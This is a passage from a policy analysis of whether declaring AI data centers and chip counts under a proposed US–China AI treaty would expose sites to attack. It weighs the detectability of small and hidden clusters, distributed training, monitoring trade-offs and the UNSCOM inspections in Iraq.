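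| 100 | 130 kW | Miotti and colleagues | Ordinary air conditioning; the cluster fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 |
| 16 | 21 kW | The MIRI draft's final threshold | Nothing | 64,000 |

Data centers quickly become harder to recognize from outside below about 10,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* bases this limit on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, including a small university cluster. Four buildings is a small sample, and classifying preselected images is easier than searching a country. But cooling equipment also suggests that small sites are harder to identify. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a small building with cooling towers stands out, but one with a chiller does not.

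If only sites with around 10,000 chips or more had to be declared, a major power would probably learn of few it couldn't find for itself. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to check one by one. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Most of those were not AI sites, but the MIRI threshold is only a fifth of 0.1 megawatts. A register with that threshold would plausibly reveal thousands of places missing from every public map of AI data centers, including Epoch AI's, which has 99.

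Very few small and hidden sites would matter to an attacker targeting computing capacity. An attacker would have to destroy 10,000 clusters of 100 H100s to have the same effect as destroying the Abilene data center (last column of the table). Scher and colleagues also expect the vast majority of AI chips to be in relatively few facilities.

However, size is sometimes a poor guide to value. In a country with few chips, a small cluster can be a national asset, as Yandex's supercomputers were with a combined total of roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. A small cluster might also do military work or hold an important developer's unreleased models. A register of chips and owners would reveal such a cluster's importance only if the owner's name suggested it.

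The MIRI draft would also empty many of the small sites it revealed, because it would merge small clusters. Under an appendix, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The appendix allows two years for the smallest ones, although the main text sets a deadline of 120 days. The register would start with sites that a major power probably already knew about, and by the time it reached the obscure ones, many of their chips would be leaving. An agreement that had the same threshold but didn't merge clusters would give a rival a lasting list of small sites.

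### Can a state hide a large cluster?

Scher and colleagues argue that the largest clusters are the easiest to find because of their buildings, power use, staff and dependence on normal chip suppliers. A state could bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues still suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, in case a state had secretly converted one into a data center.

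*How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious. It cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it says one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. It notes that researchers have done little work on concealment.

The most detailed public study of a hiding place, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), covers a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing types of submarine cable could carry, and the sea would cool it. But it would also need 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each, and Microsoft's best-known test capsule, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland, drew only 240 kilowatts.

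Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a large cluster on the seabed. Technicians in a large cluster are constantly reseating connectors, cleaning optical fibers and replacing parts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, failures would interrupt a run on 100,000 chips every half hour. Technicians can't walk into a capsule on the seabed, so the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep raising capsules to the surface. Teague and colleagues think that only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than about cost would try.

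A rival would have trouble finding the underwater cluster once it was running. In open water about 35 meters deep, even a gentle current would spread the heat enough to keep surface warming below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but the microphones would usually have to be in the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

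Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables, and few shipyards can build the capsules. A state that finished building before the agreement began would avoid this scrutiny, but its repair ships would probably attract attention later.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or in a building that looked like an ordinary factory than underwater, because technicians could reach the chips and the builders wouldn't need specialized ships. This ranking is a judgment, since they calculated heat and noise only for an underwater cluster. They also think that sites on land may be easier to detect once complete. Scher and Thiergart point out that geophysical methods for detecting underground construction already exist.

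Power use could still give away a disguised building. A steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a paper mill, a chip factory or a large hospital campus, but far fewer ordinary facilities draw 150 megawatts.

A state could also hide chips at a site it had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips hidden among other machines in a declared server room, in areas that supposedly contain none, and in secret rooms. An attacker would already have the site's address, so the hidden chips would mainly affect its estimate of the site's importance.

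### Spreading training over many sites

A developer could also avoid having a conspicuous site by dividing a training run among many small ones. Developers normally put the chips for a training run together because the chips constantly exchange data over very fast links. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes over an ordinary internet connection. If every site stayed below the reporting threshold, the whole network would be missing from the register.

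Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled this for MIRI and found that such networks could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training. But over a 100-megabit connection, the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster, and the extra cost grows with scale. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for ten times as many. Even then, the larger model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with a fifth of the computation.

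Experiments are still far from that scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative run of this kind as of March, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by Rahman's figures, roughly half the ceiling in the MIRI draft and less than 1% of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.

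The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the results promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters and warns about delays between distant sites. That warning applies most to standard training methods. Rahman expects delays to matter little when sites synchronize rarely, but acknowledges that the model's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies and are extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. A secret run somewhat above the MIRI ceiling therefore looks credible, but the case for a secret frontier run over thousands of tiny sites still depends on extrapolation.

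Dividing a run among a few large sites is more practical but hides nothing. Rahman cites a study that found it technically feasible to link 23 data centers with a total power of 10 gigawatts, an average of more than 400 megawatts each.

A network of tiny sites would be hard to see from above, but many people would know about it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and that some would probably report the operation. It calls lasting secrecy highly unlikely. Rahman's paper, however, rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against governments. It expects a registry that verifies chip locations to be moderately effective against governments.

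To make such networks more expensive, MIRI now proposes that owners also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. Under that rule, 17 of Nvidia's older 80-gigabyte A100s would count, although they have only about a third of the computing capacity of 16 H100s. The rule would add small clusters to the register, and these matter least to an attacker. Raising the threshold to protect small sites would make cheating through such networks easier. Negotiators might instead let each government keep the entries for small clusters and share only totals, with inspectors checking a sample.

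### Finding a covert site by elimination and subtraction

A rival looking for a covert site could cross the declared sites off its list of suspects. It could also subtract the declared chips from its estimate of the number the other state had bought. The examples below use invented numbers to show how much each method would help.

A declaration helps a rival find a covert site by ruling out other buildings, so it helps less if the rival has already ruled out many of them. Suppose a rival knows of 200 buildings with enough power and cooling for a large AI cluster, and one of them is a covert site. The state then declares 150 of the others as AI data centers, which leaves 50 suspects. If the rival had no other intelligence about the buildings, the chance that any given suspect is the covert site rises from 0.5% to 2%. But if it already knew that 120 of the 150 were AI data centers, it had only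 80 suspects to begin with, and the chance rises from 1.25% to 2%.

The rival may also find it hard to rule out the sites that were not declared. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, according to government figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, and a list of AI data centers would not account for any of them. Ruling out the declared sites would mislead the rival if the hidden chips were in a secret room at one of them.

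Subtraction gives a number instead of a place:

hidden chips = chips bought − chips lost, retired or resold − chips declared

Suppose that a state has bought a million H100-equivalents and no longer has 30,000 of them. It declares 870,000 and hides 100,000. The rival's estimate of purchases happens to be correct, but has a standard error of 10%, or 100,000 chips. Its estimate of losses has a standard error of 10,000. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is

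√(100,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 100,500

The rival's best estimate is 100,000 hidden chips, but the 90% range runs from less than zero to about 265,000, so the rival cannot tell whether the state has hidden any.

The declaration still helps. Without it, the rival would have to subtract its own count of chips at known sites from the estimated total. If that count were 600,000, with a standard error of 60,000, 370,000 chips would be unexplained. Most would be in ordinary small sites, but the rival would have no way of knowing that, and up to about 560,000 could be in secret ones. The declaration halves that upper limit. It also makes any remaining gap more suspicious, because the state can no longer attribute it to unmapped small sites.

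| What the rival has | 90% range if 100,000 chips are hidden | 90% range if 10,000 chips are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No declaration, 10% error in purchases | 0 to 560,000 | 0 to 560,000 |
| Declaration, 10% error | 0 to 265,000 | 0 to 175,000 |
| Declaration, 5% error | 16,000 to 184,000 | 0 to 94,000 |
| Declaration, 2% error | 63,000 to 137,000 | 0 to 47,000 |

Subtraction can reveal a large covert cluster if the rival has excellent purchase data, but it would miss a cluster of 10,000 chips in every case in the table. Public data are not nearly good enough for this method. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million of them might remain unaccounted for even after more work. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That range spans 900,000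 chips, nine times the size of the larger hidden cluster in the example.

A state with access to manufacturers' sales records could do much better. Scher and colleagues propose letting international inspectors check samples of these records against declarations, and they think that even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels. In the example, the hidden cluster becomes visible when the error in estimated purchases falls from 10% to 2%. Without good sales records, a declaration would be of limited use for finding hidden clusters.

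The state could try to close the gap by falsely listing the hidden chips at its declared sites. The national total would then add up, but those sites would hold about 10% fewer chips than declared. This shortfall is well within the error of a satellite estimate, so the rival would need inspectors to discover it.

The two methods work better together. A hundred thousand missing H100s would need about 130 megawatts, so the rival could rule out every suspect building with less power. If 10 of the 50 remained, each would have a 10% chance of being the covert site. This works only if the chips are all in one place. If the state had split them among ten 13-megawatt buildings, the rival would have wrongly ruled out all ten.

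Information that looks harmless in a declaration can become revealing when combined with other data. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point about AI monitoring in general. A rival could read even a narrow compliance report alongside satellite images and data on power use, hiring and supply chains. States also have to consider what a rival might later work out from stored data with better analytical tools.

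### Would fear of attack make states disperse or hide their chips?

Daley expects a state that worries about spying to share less, which makes its rivals less sure that it has no hidden clusters. The rivals then demand more access, which makes the state worry more. The same fear could also affect what states build.

A Rest of World article by Rina Chandran, quoted in the blog post *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, reports that countries are considering smaller, distributed data centers instead of giant hubs. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* raises a concern about economies that depend on a few dozen very large campuses. It adds that the United States and China have most of their data centers at home, where only the most aggressive attacker would strike.

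These concerns arose without any compute declarations, and rivals can already find the largest campuses. A declaration would make the most difference to a state that had dispersed its chips and was relying on secrecy to protect them. A low threshold would reveal those sites, though they would still be far apart. The MIRI draft would go further and undo some of the dispersal, and a defense ministry might well object more to that than to declaring the sites.

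Dispersal and concealment are also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. At the same rate, a year's delay would cost a site of 150 to 200 megawatts, the size of the imagined underwater cluster, roughly $750 million to $1 billion. Secrecy would probably slow construction, and a covert site could not openly sell its capacity. A government that wanted the chips for military work would care less about lost revenue, but it would still have to wait longer for them.

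Companies have shown little interest in building data centers underground. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* reports that hardened sites cost more. Guidepost Solutions (2026), a security consultancy, quotes John Bekisz as saying in that article that few data center companies are building underground and many are adding security to sites above ground. Guidepost published the quotation on March 4, three days after the first strikes on Amazon's data centers, so it shows what companies did before the war, not how they responded to it.

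Hiding a site could also provoke the attack that a state feared. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues accept narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last-resort "protective action." If a rival found a large cluster that a state had hidden only to protect it, the state would look much like one that was cheating and might be unable to prove otherwise.

A state that fears attack therefore has better reason to spread out its declared capacity than to hide it. Spreading it out costs less when the sites answer customers' questions than when they train a model together, because each site can work largely on its own. Hiding capacity makes more sense for a state that already intends to break the agreement, and a declaration would do little to create that intention. However, the cost estimates describe companies and peacetime projects, and a government that expected a war might pay far more to hide some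 of its chips.

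## What does an official, complete list add to separate sightings?

A rival can learn things from a complete list of data centers that no single entry contains, and it can rely on them if inspectors check the list. People who think declarations are harmless usually argue that large data centers are visible and rivals already watch them, so a list would only repeat what the rivals know. They are right about where the largest campuses are.

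### The case that a list repeats what rivals know

Both premises hold best for a major power watching gigawatt campuses. They are weaker for small sites, and for a state with modest intelligence services that has to rely on incomplete public maps.

Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spying to show even a major power only the broad shape of a rival's investments in computing and energy, not reliable details of what the computers do. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification.

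A list of data centers can help enforce an agreement even if it contains nothing new, because it commits the owner. Once a state has declared 50 sites and called the list complete, a 51st is evidence of a violation, which it wouldn't have been before the declaration. Inspectors could therefore get a lot of use out of a list that gave an attacker almost nothing, so the fact that they want one doesn't show that it would reveal anything new. This is the best argument that declarations add little, and it works well for the addresses of big campuses. It doesn't work for facts that only the owner knows, such as chip types, or for what a rival can learn from the list as a whole.

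### What a rival could learn from the whole list

Confirmation by the owner matters more for a group of sites than for any one of them. Suppose a rival has identified 20 large AI data centers and is 95% sure about each. If its doubts are independent, the chance that it is right about all 20 is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. A trustworthy list would raise that to nearly 100%, while adding only about five percentage points to the rival's confidence in each site.

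A national total shows what share of a country's capacity each site holds. Given Epoch AI's range for Huawei's Horinger campus and ChinaTalk's range for China's total supply, the campus could hold from under 1% to almost 8% of the country's capacity. Adding up more sightings would give only a minimum for the total, whereas an honest declaration would reduce the range to a single figure.

A list also lets a rival test whether anything is missing from it. If the rival has found 40 sites by itself without revealing which ones, and all 40 appear on the other state's list, the list is more likely to be complete. If the 40 were a random sample of that state's sites, the rival could be 95% confident that the list omitted no more than about 7% of the sites, because a list with a larger gap would have had less than a 5% chance of including all 40. Without the list, the same 40 sightings would not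 show how many other sites existed.

A rival finds conspicuous sites first and a cheating state hides the others, so real sightings aren't a random sample. The test can therefore give good assurance about large, ordinary data centers but very little about covert ones. The test also fails if the state knows which sites its rival has found, because the state can then declare only those.

Iraq tried something like this in 1991, when the United Nations required it to disclose its weapons programs after the Gulf War. Its first declaration was false, and Iraqi officials had designed it to reveal nothing new. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on captured Iraqi records, describes how Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, instructed the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure: "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Iraq made large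 new admissions only in 1995, after Kamil defected and it had to assume he had told everything.

Regular updates let a rival measure change. Two honest counts 90 days apart show how fast a state is adding chips and where it is putting them. Advance notice of a chip transfer would also show the rival where and when to point its satellites.

The last advantage is that everyone works from the same record. Separate sightings can be hard to combine, because it isn't always clear whether two reports describe the same place. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so a careless analyst could count one site three times. A register with one entry per site prevents this. The MIRI register would also include chip serial numbers, which a rival could use to match entries to sales records or stolen purchase orders. If the register leaked, a state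 with modest intelligence services would get, in one file, the information a major power had spent years collecting.

These benefits depend on the list being true, but some parts are easier to believe than others. A state has good reason to leave sites out and usually little reason to invent them, since a satellite or an inspector might expose an empty building. A rival can therefore put some trust in the entries of an unchecked list, apart from possible decoys. It should put much less trust in the total or in the claim that nothing is missing, which are valuable only if someone checks them.

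### When monitoring becomes too dangerous to accept

Checking declarations raises a problem much older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring good enough to reassure one state may expose the other's weaknesses, and they model when this makes agreement impossible.

In the model, one state may secretly build up its forces while another state watches it. In each period, the build-up costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it doesn't succeed, the watching state detects the attempt with probability *τ*. The state that could arm will resist the temptation to do so secretly only if

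δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with its new weapons than if the watching state caught and punished it, and *δ* discounts the future. On the left side, *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses that reward if the watching state detects the build-up or if the build-up succeeds, because success becomes known at once.

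The faster a state could cheat, the larger the share of attempts its rival needs to detect. For example, take the invented values *δ* = 0.95, *S* = 2, *G* = 6 and *k* = 0.1. If a secret build-up has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs to detect at least 16% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, it needs to detect at least 43%.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. When a rival's own satellites and spies are enough to meet it, the two sides can make an agreement without inspections. Otherwise the monitored state has to open itself up, and the agreement must also meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not give the watching state so much useful information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. They predict that agreement will fail when one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely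 allow. In their model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their evidence includes the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The Washington treaty listed ships but did not provide for inspection, and the British Admiralty later judged that inspecting the number of ships was "clearly unnecessary." Aircraft were different because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Inspectors could have checked them, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, and the powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

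These cases fit the theory well, though they don't prove that the trade-off was decisive. Officials who cited security when they refused inspections may have had other reasons too. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can also make arms control possible.

### Visible sites, invisible use

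As with a battleship, rivals can see that a large AI data center exists and roughly how big it is, so a list of such sites should meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements fairly easily. But as with an aircraft factory, they can't see the work going on inside, which here means what the chips are doing.

Daley makes a similar comparison with missile silos, which are easy to see and recognize, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To check that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state could mobilize its computing capacity, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

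The danger depends on what else the site contains. Coe and Vaynman expect more trouble where what inspectors need to see is kept near other secrets, or where the government conceals most of its affairs. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have picked up targeting information. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice for verification. That would be difficult for a cloud company that serves both an army and a bank from the same data hall.

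If the two countries exchanged lists, Beijing would probably learn less than an analyst in Washington who relies on public sources, because permits and company statements already reveal much more about American data centers than about Chinese ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States thought during the Cold War that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favored inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. China might likewise object to AI declarations because it would reveal more than it learned. How much the US government would gain depends on what its intelligence agencies already know, which isn't public.

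### What better analysis could extract from compliance data

Daley's main argument, published in August 2026, is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A long series of these reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, even if each report alone were harmless. Records of which chips were available and when they failed could show how reliable a country's computing capacity is.

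Better software would help the watching state detect cheating from less data. It would also help it learn things unrelated to cheating from the same data, even years later, so the monitored state has to plan for the worst case. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the amount of monitoring a rival needs and the amount that is safe to allow. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe amount falls faster than the needed amount. Daley argues that this could happen but offers no measurement, and none is possible yet because no such agreement exists.

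Daley's proposed remedy is filterability, which means the monitored state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The system should also separate the answer about compliance from all other information. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile state.

The argument is much stronger for records of use than for a list of sites. A register of 50 data centers, updated quarterly, would contain 200 entries a year, each with little more than a place, an owner and some chips. A rival could learn about growth and purchasing from the register but hardly anything about experiments, and would learn far more from daily logs from the same sites.

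### What inspections in Iraq gave the planners of the 1998 strikes

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, after UN inspectors had spent more than seven years there. The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. More than 7,000 inspectors served, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). On December 15 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The strikes, which the Americans called Operation Desert Fox, began the next day and lasted 70 hours.

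In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), the defense analyst William Arkin made the most direct claim that the inspections served the attack. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. His sources were the target list and almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police and guard units, while only 13 were facilities linked to banned weapons or missiles. In 1991 American aircraft had hit just two installations associated with Saddam's protection. In 1998 such sites made up a fifth of the list, and planners knew which battalion used which barracks.

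In *Operation DESERT FOX*, a US Air Force journal article, Conversino (2005) agrees that planners benefited from UNSCOM's information, but cites Arkin, so the two accounts may not be independent. UNSCOM was monitoring 63 missile-related sites, and its inspectors had recorded where the hardest-to-replace equipment was inside some of them. The attackers hit 11 weapons-industry sites, nearly all for missiles. A section of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry report, *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, quotes a think tank's finding that the bombing damaged a few workshops in half a dozen declared missile facilities. Satellites could have shown the factories, but were much less likely to show which machines inside would be hardest to replace.

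The US government admitted part of this. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors began to carry radio scanners in 1996 to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The security forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam. In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent intercepted messages to its National Security Agency. The US government gave UNSCOM's leaders only what it considered relevant to their work.

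Officials disagreed about what the intercepts were for and how useful they had been. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts that press reports in January 1999 claimed the intercepts had helped Washington choose targets. The Clinton administration answered that UN resolutions called for intelligence support and that Iraq was to blame for using the same forces for both jobs. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. The State Department denied only that the United States had worked with UNSCOM *for the purpose* of undermining the regime. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) pointed out that this left open whether a search for weapons had produced other useful intelligence. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had posed as inspectors for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The White House acknowledged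 gathering intelligence but refused to discuss whether UNSCOM had been told, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

American officials told Lippman and Gellman that the material Washington kept was of little value against the Iraqi government, whereas Arkin described an unprecedented bonanza. The officials were defending themselves against a scandal, and Arkin's sources may have wanted credit for a precise operation. Planners also had satellites and long experience of patrolling Iraq's skies, which explains much of what they knew about air defenses. No public record shows which targets they would have missed without UNSCOM. Inspections fairly clearly improved their knowledge of what buildings were for and what was inside, but it is unclear by how much.

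The inspections did not give planners a set of chemical or biological weapons sites to bomb. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, wanted to strike only sites that planners had identified with a high degree of certainty, and Arkin writes that they couldn't identify actual weapons sites that well. According to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Unceartain After Strikes on Iraq*, Defense Secretary William Cohen instead cited the risk to civilians in buildings with mixed uses. Investigators later found that Iraq had no large stockpiles, so there may have been little to find. Still, Zinni's rule shows how an owner's confirmation could matter, because a cautious commander might hold off on striking a probable site until its owner confirmed it.

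Scholars also disagree about why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared for the regime's security, and that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds support for that explanation mainly from 1998 on. It argues that the biggest obstacle before then was that Iraq's leaders didn't believe disclosure would ever end the sanctions. If so, fear of exposure explains less of the case than Coe and Vaynman suggest.

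### What the list reveals and what inspectors reveal

Iraq's early declarations contained little that was new, and the intelligence that caused the scandal came from the inspectors and their equipment. Under an AI agreement, too, declarations could reveal little that is new while inspections produce the sensitive intelligence.

| Item | From the list alone | From inspections to check it |
|---|---|---|
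| Location of large campuses | Almost nothing new | Nothing more |
| Chip numbers and types | The owner's figures | Figures that a rival can trust |
| National total and completeness | A claim that may be false | Some assurance, if inspectors can also visit undeclared sites |
| Interior | Nothing, unless the agreement requires plans | Halls, equipment and security arrangements |
| Use | Nothing, unless the agreement requires it | Possibly a good deal, from logs, staff and monitoring devices |

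Negotiators can choose how much of the information in the last column reaches the other side. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 became possible partly because the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and instead proposed a sensor at one factory. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, using network taps that both sides have vetted. In Iraq, by contrast, one country supplied the listening equipment and controlled the information it produced.

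Another option is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but each side would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and that the other side hadn't infiltrated it. The UN tried to repair that trust after 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a review panel urged the UN to use its own employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that UNSCOM's successor at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. The MIRI draft treaty would do the reverse for AI by requiring its technical body to pass its inspection results to both Washington and Beijing.

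## For which attackers and aims would the extra detail matter?

Under the MIRI draft, the register would go to the US and Chinese governments, which probably need it least for finding data centers. A regional state or an armed group would learn more from it, but would need a leak or a sympathetic contact in one of those governments to get it.

### What each attacker would learn

The table gives a rough judgment of what an honest, detailed register would add for each type of attacker. A major power with its own satellites and spies would mainly learn what is inside buildings it had already found. A regional state would learn that too, along with the locations of many smaller sites. An armed group could already find the best-known campuses on free public maps, so the most useful new information for it would be the addresses of small data centers.

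| Declared item | Major power | Regional state | Armed group with a leaked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of large campuses | Almost nothing | Some searching saved | Little |
| Locations of small sites | Some new, mostly below 10,000 chips | Mostly new | Nearly all new |
| Chip types and numbers | Exact figures in place of estimates | Mostly new | New, but of little use |
| Links between chips | Largely new | New | New, but of little use |
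| National total | A check on its own estimate | Probably its first reliable figure | Of little use |

An armed group would gain most from the entries for small sites, such as a room with a few hundred chips, because it may be able to attack one of these even if it can't attack a guarded campus. These entries matter least to a major power.

Addresses also stay useful for longer after a leak than chip counts do, since a building may hold computers for many years. The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that have the file, whatever the risk from each one. If each government had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be 33% with two governments and 87% with ten.

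A government might also deliberately pass entries on to others. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, lists covertly hiring local criminals for sabotage among the steps that China might take against American AI projects. A register would add little if the target were a famous campus, but it could add a lot for obscure sites. This is another reason to let governments keep the entries for small clusters to themselves and share only totals.

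### Coercion: hitting one prominent site

An attacker who wants to coerce a rival needs one site that the rival values and the public will notice. Owners already advertise the value and prominence of their large campuses, and Iran threatened Stargate UAE in 2026 without a declaration to consult. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as increasingly likely to interest adversaries who want to harm a rival. An exact chip count might direct such an adversary to a slightly larger site, but threatening a country's second-largest campus would work about as well as threatening its largest.

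*AI Sovereignty* (2026) also considers coercion without missiles, through cyberattacks, supply chain disruption, and propaganda that feeds local resentment of data centers and the power and water projects they need. For propaganda, an attacker would learn more from local newspapers than from a chip register.

### Delaying a particular AI project

An attacker who wants to slow down one developer's next model has to know where that developer is training it. The attacker can't learn this from addresses, chip counts and owners' names when the developer rents its computing capacity, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1.

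If a developer rented space at four similar campuses but trained its next model at only one, an attacker who knew only the four addresses would have a one-in-four chance of picking the right campus. A register of owners and chips would improve those odds only if one campus had noticeably newer hardware. A current declaration of who was using each hall, and for what, would leave the attacker little need to guess. A state worried about a particular project therefore has more reason to protect records of use than any other part of a declaration.

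Even an attack on the right campus might gain little time. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could move its training to another facility and rebuild the one it lost. Interfering with the training itself may delay the developer even less. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that developers track a model's performance closely and can go back to the last good version.

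Some ways of causing delay require no knowledge of data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. But that would hold back a whole country, not just one project.

### A disarming strike

A disarming strike depends on how much capacity survives, so the attacker needs a complete list. The figures below are an illustration and don't describe any real country. If an attacker knows of sites that hold a share *k* of a rival's capacity, attacks all of them and destroys a share *d* of what it attacks, then

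surviving share = 1 − *kd*

| Share of capacity the attacker knows of (*k*) | Survives if *d* = 0.9 | Survives if *d* = 0.5 | Survives if *d* = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37% | 65% | 92% |
| 0.95 | about 15% | about 53% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 10% | 50% | 89% |

A complete list is worth much more to an attacker who can destroy nearly everything on it. With *d* at 0.9, raising *k* from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts the surviving share by more than half, from 37% to about 15%. With *d* at 0.11, the same information makes almost no difference. The lower value comes from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. By Abecassis's account, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Nobody knows whether an attack on AI chips would do better.

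Learning about more sites may not help the United States or China attack the other's data centers. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker that can hit only 30 sites gains nothing from learning about a 200th, unless it is larger than some of the 30 the attacker would otherwise hit.

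The absolute amount of compute that survives also matters. A country with 3 million H100-equivalents would keep 1.1 million if 37% survived and 435,000 if 14.5% did. Even the smaller number is within the hundreds of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues associated with frontier development in early 2025. The surviving chips would be scattered, and many might be old, but the country could still have a serious AI program.

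The formula also assumes that the attacker knows *k*, but an attacker can't establish *k* by counting known sites. If *k* could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95, the attacker has to allow for a surviving share of 15% to 37%, even with *d* fixed at 0.9. A list that inspectors had checked would narrow this range even if the attacker already recognized every site on it, but it would not remove the doubt about covert sites.

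### Why nobody outside government knows *k*

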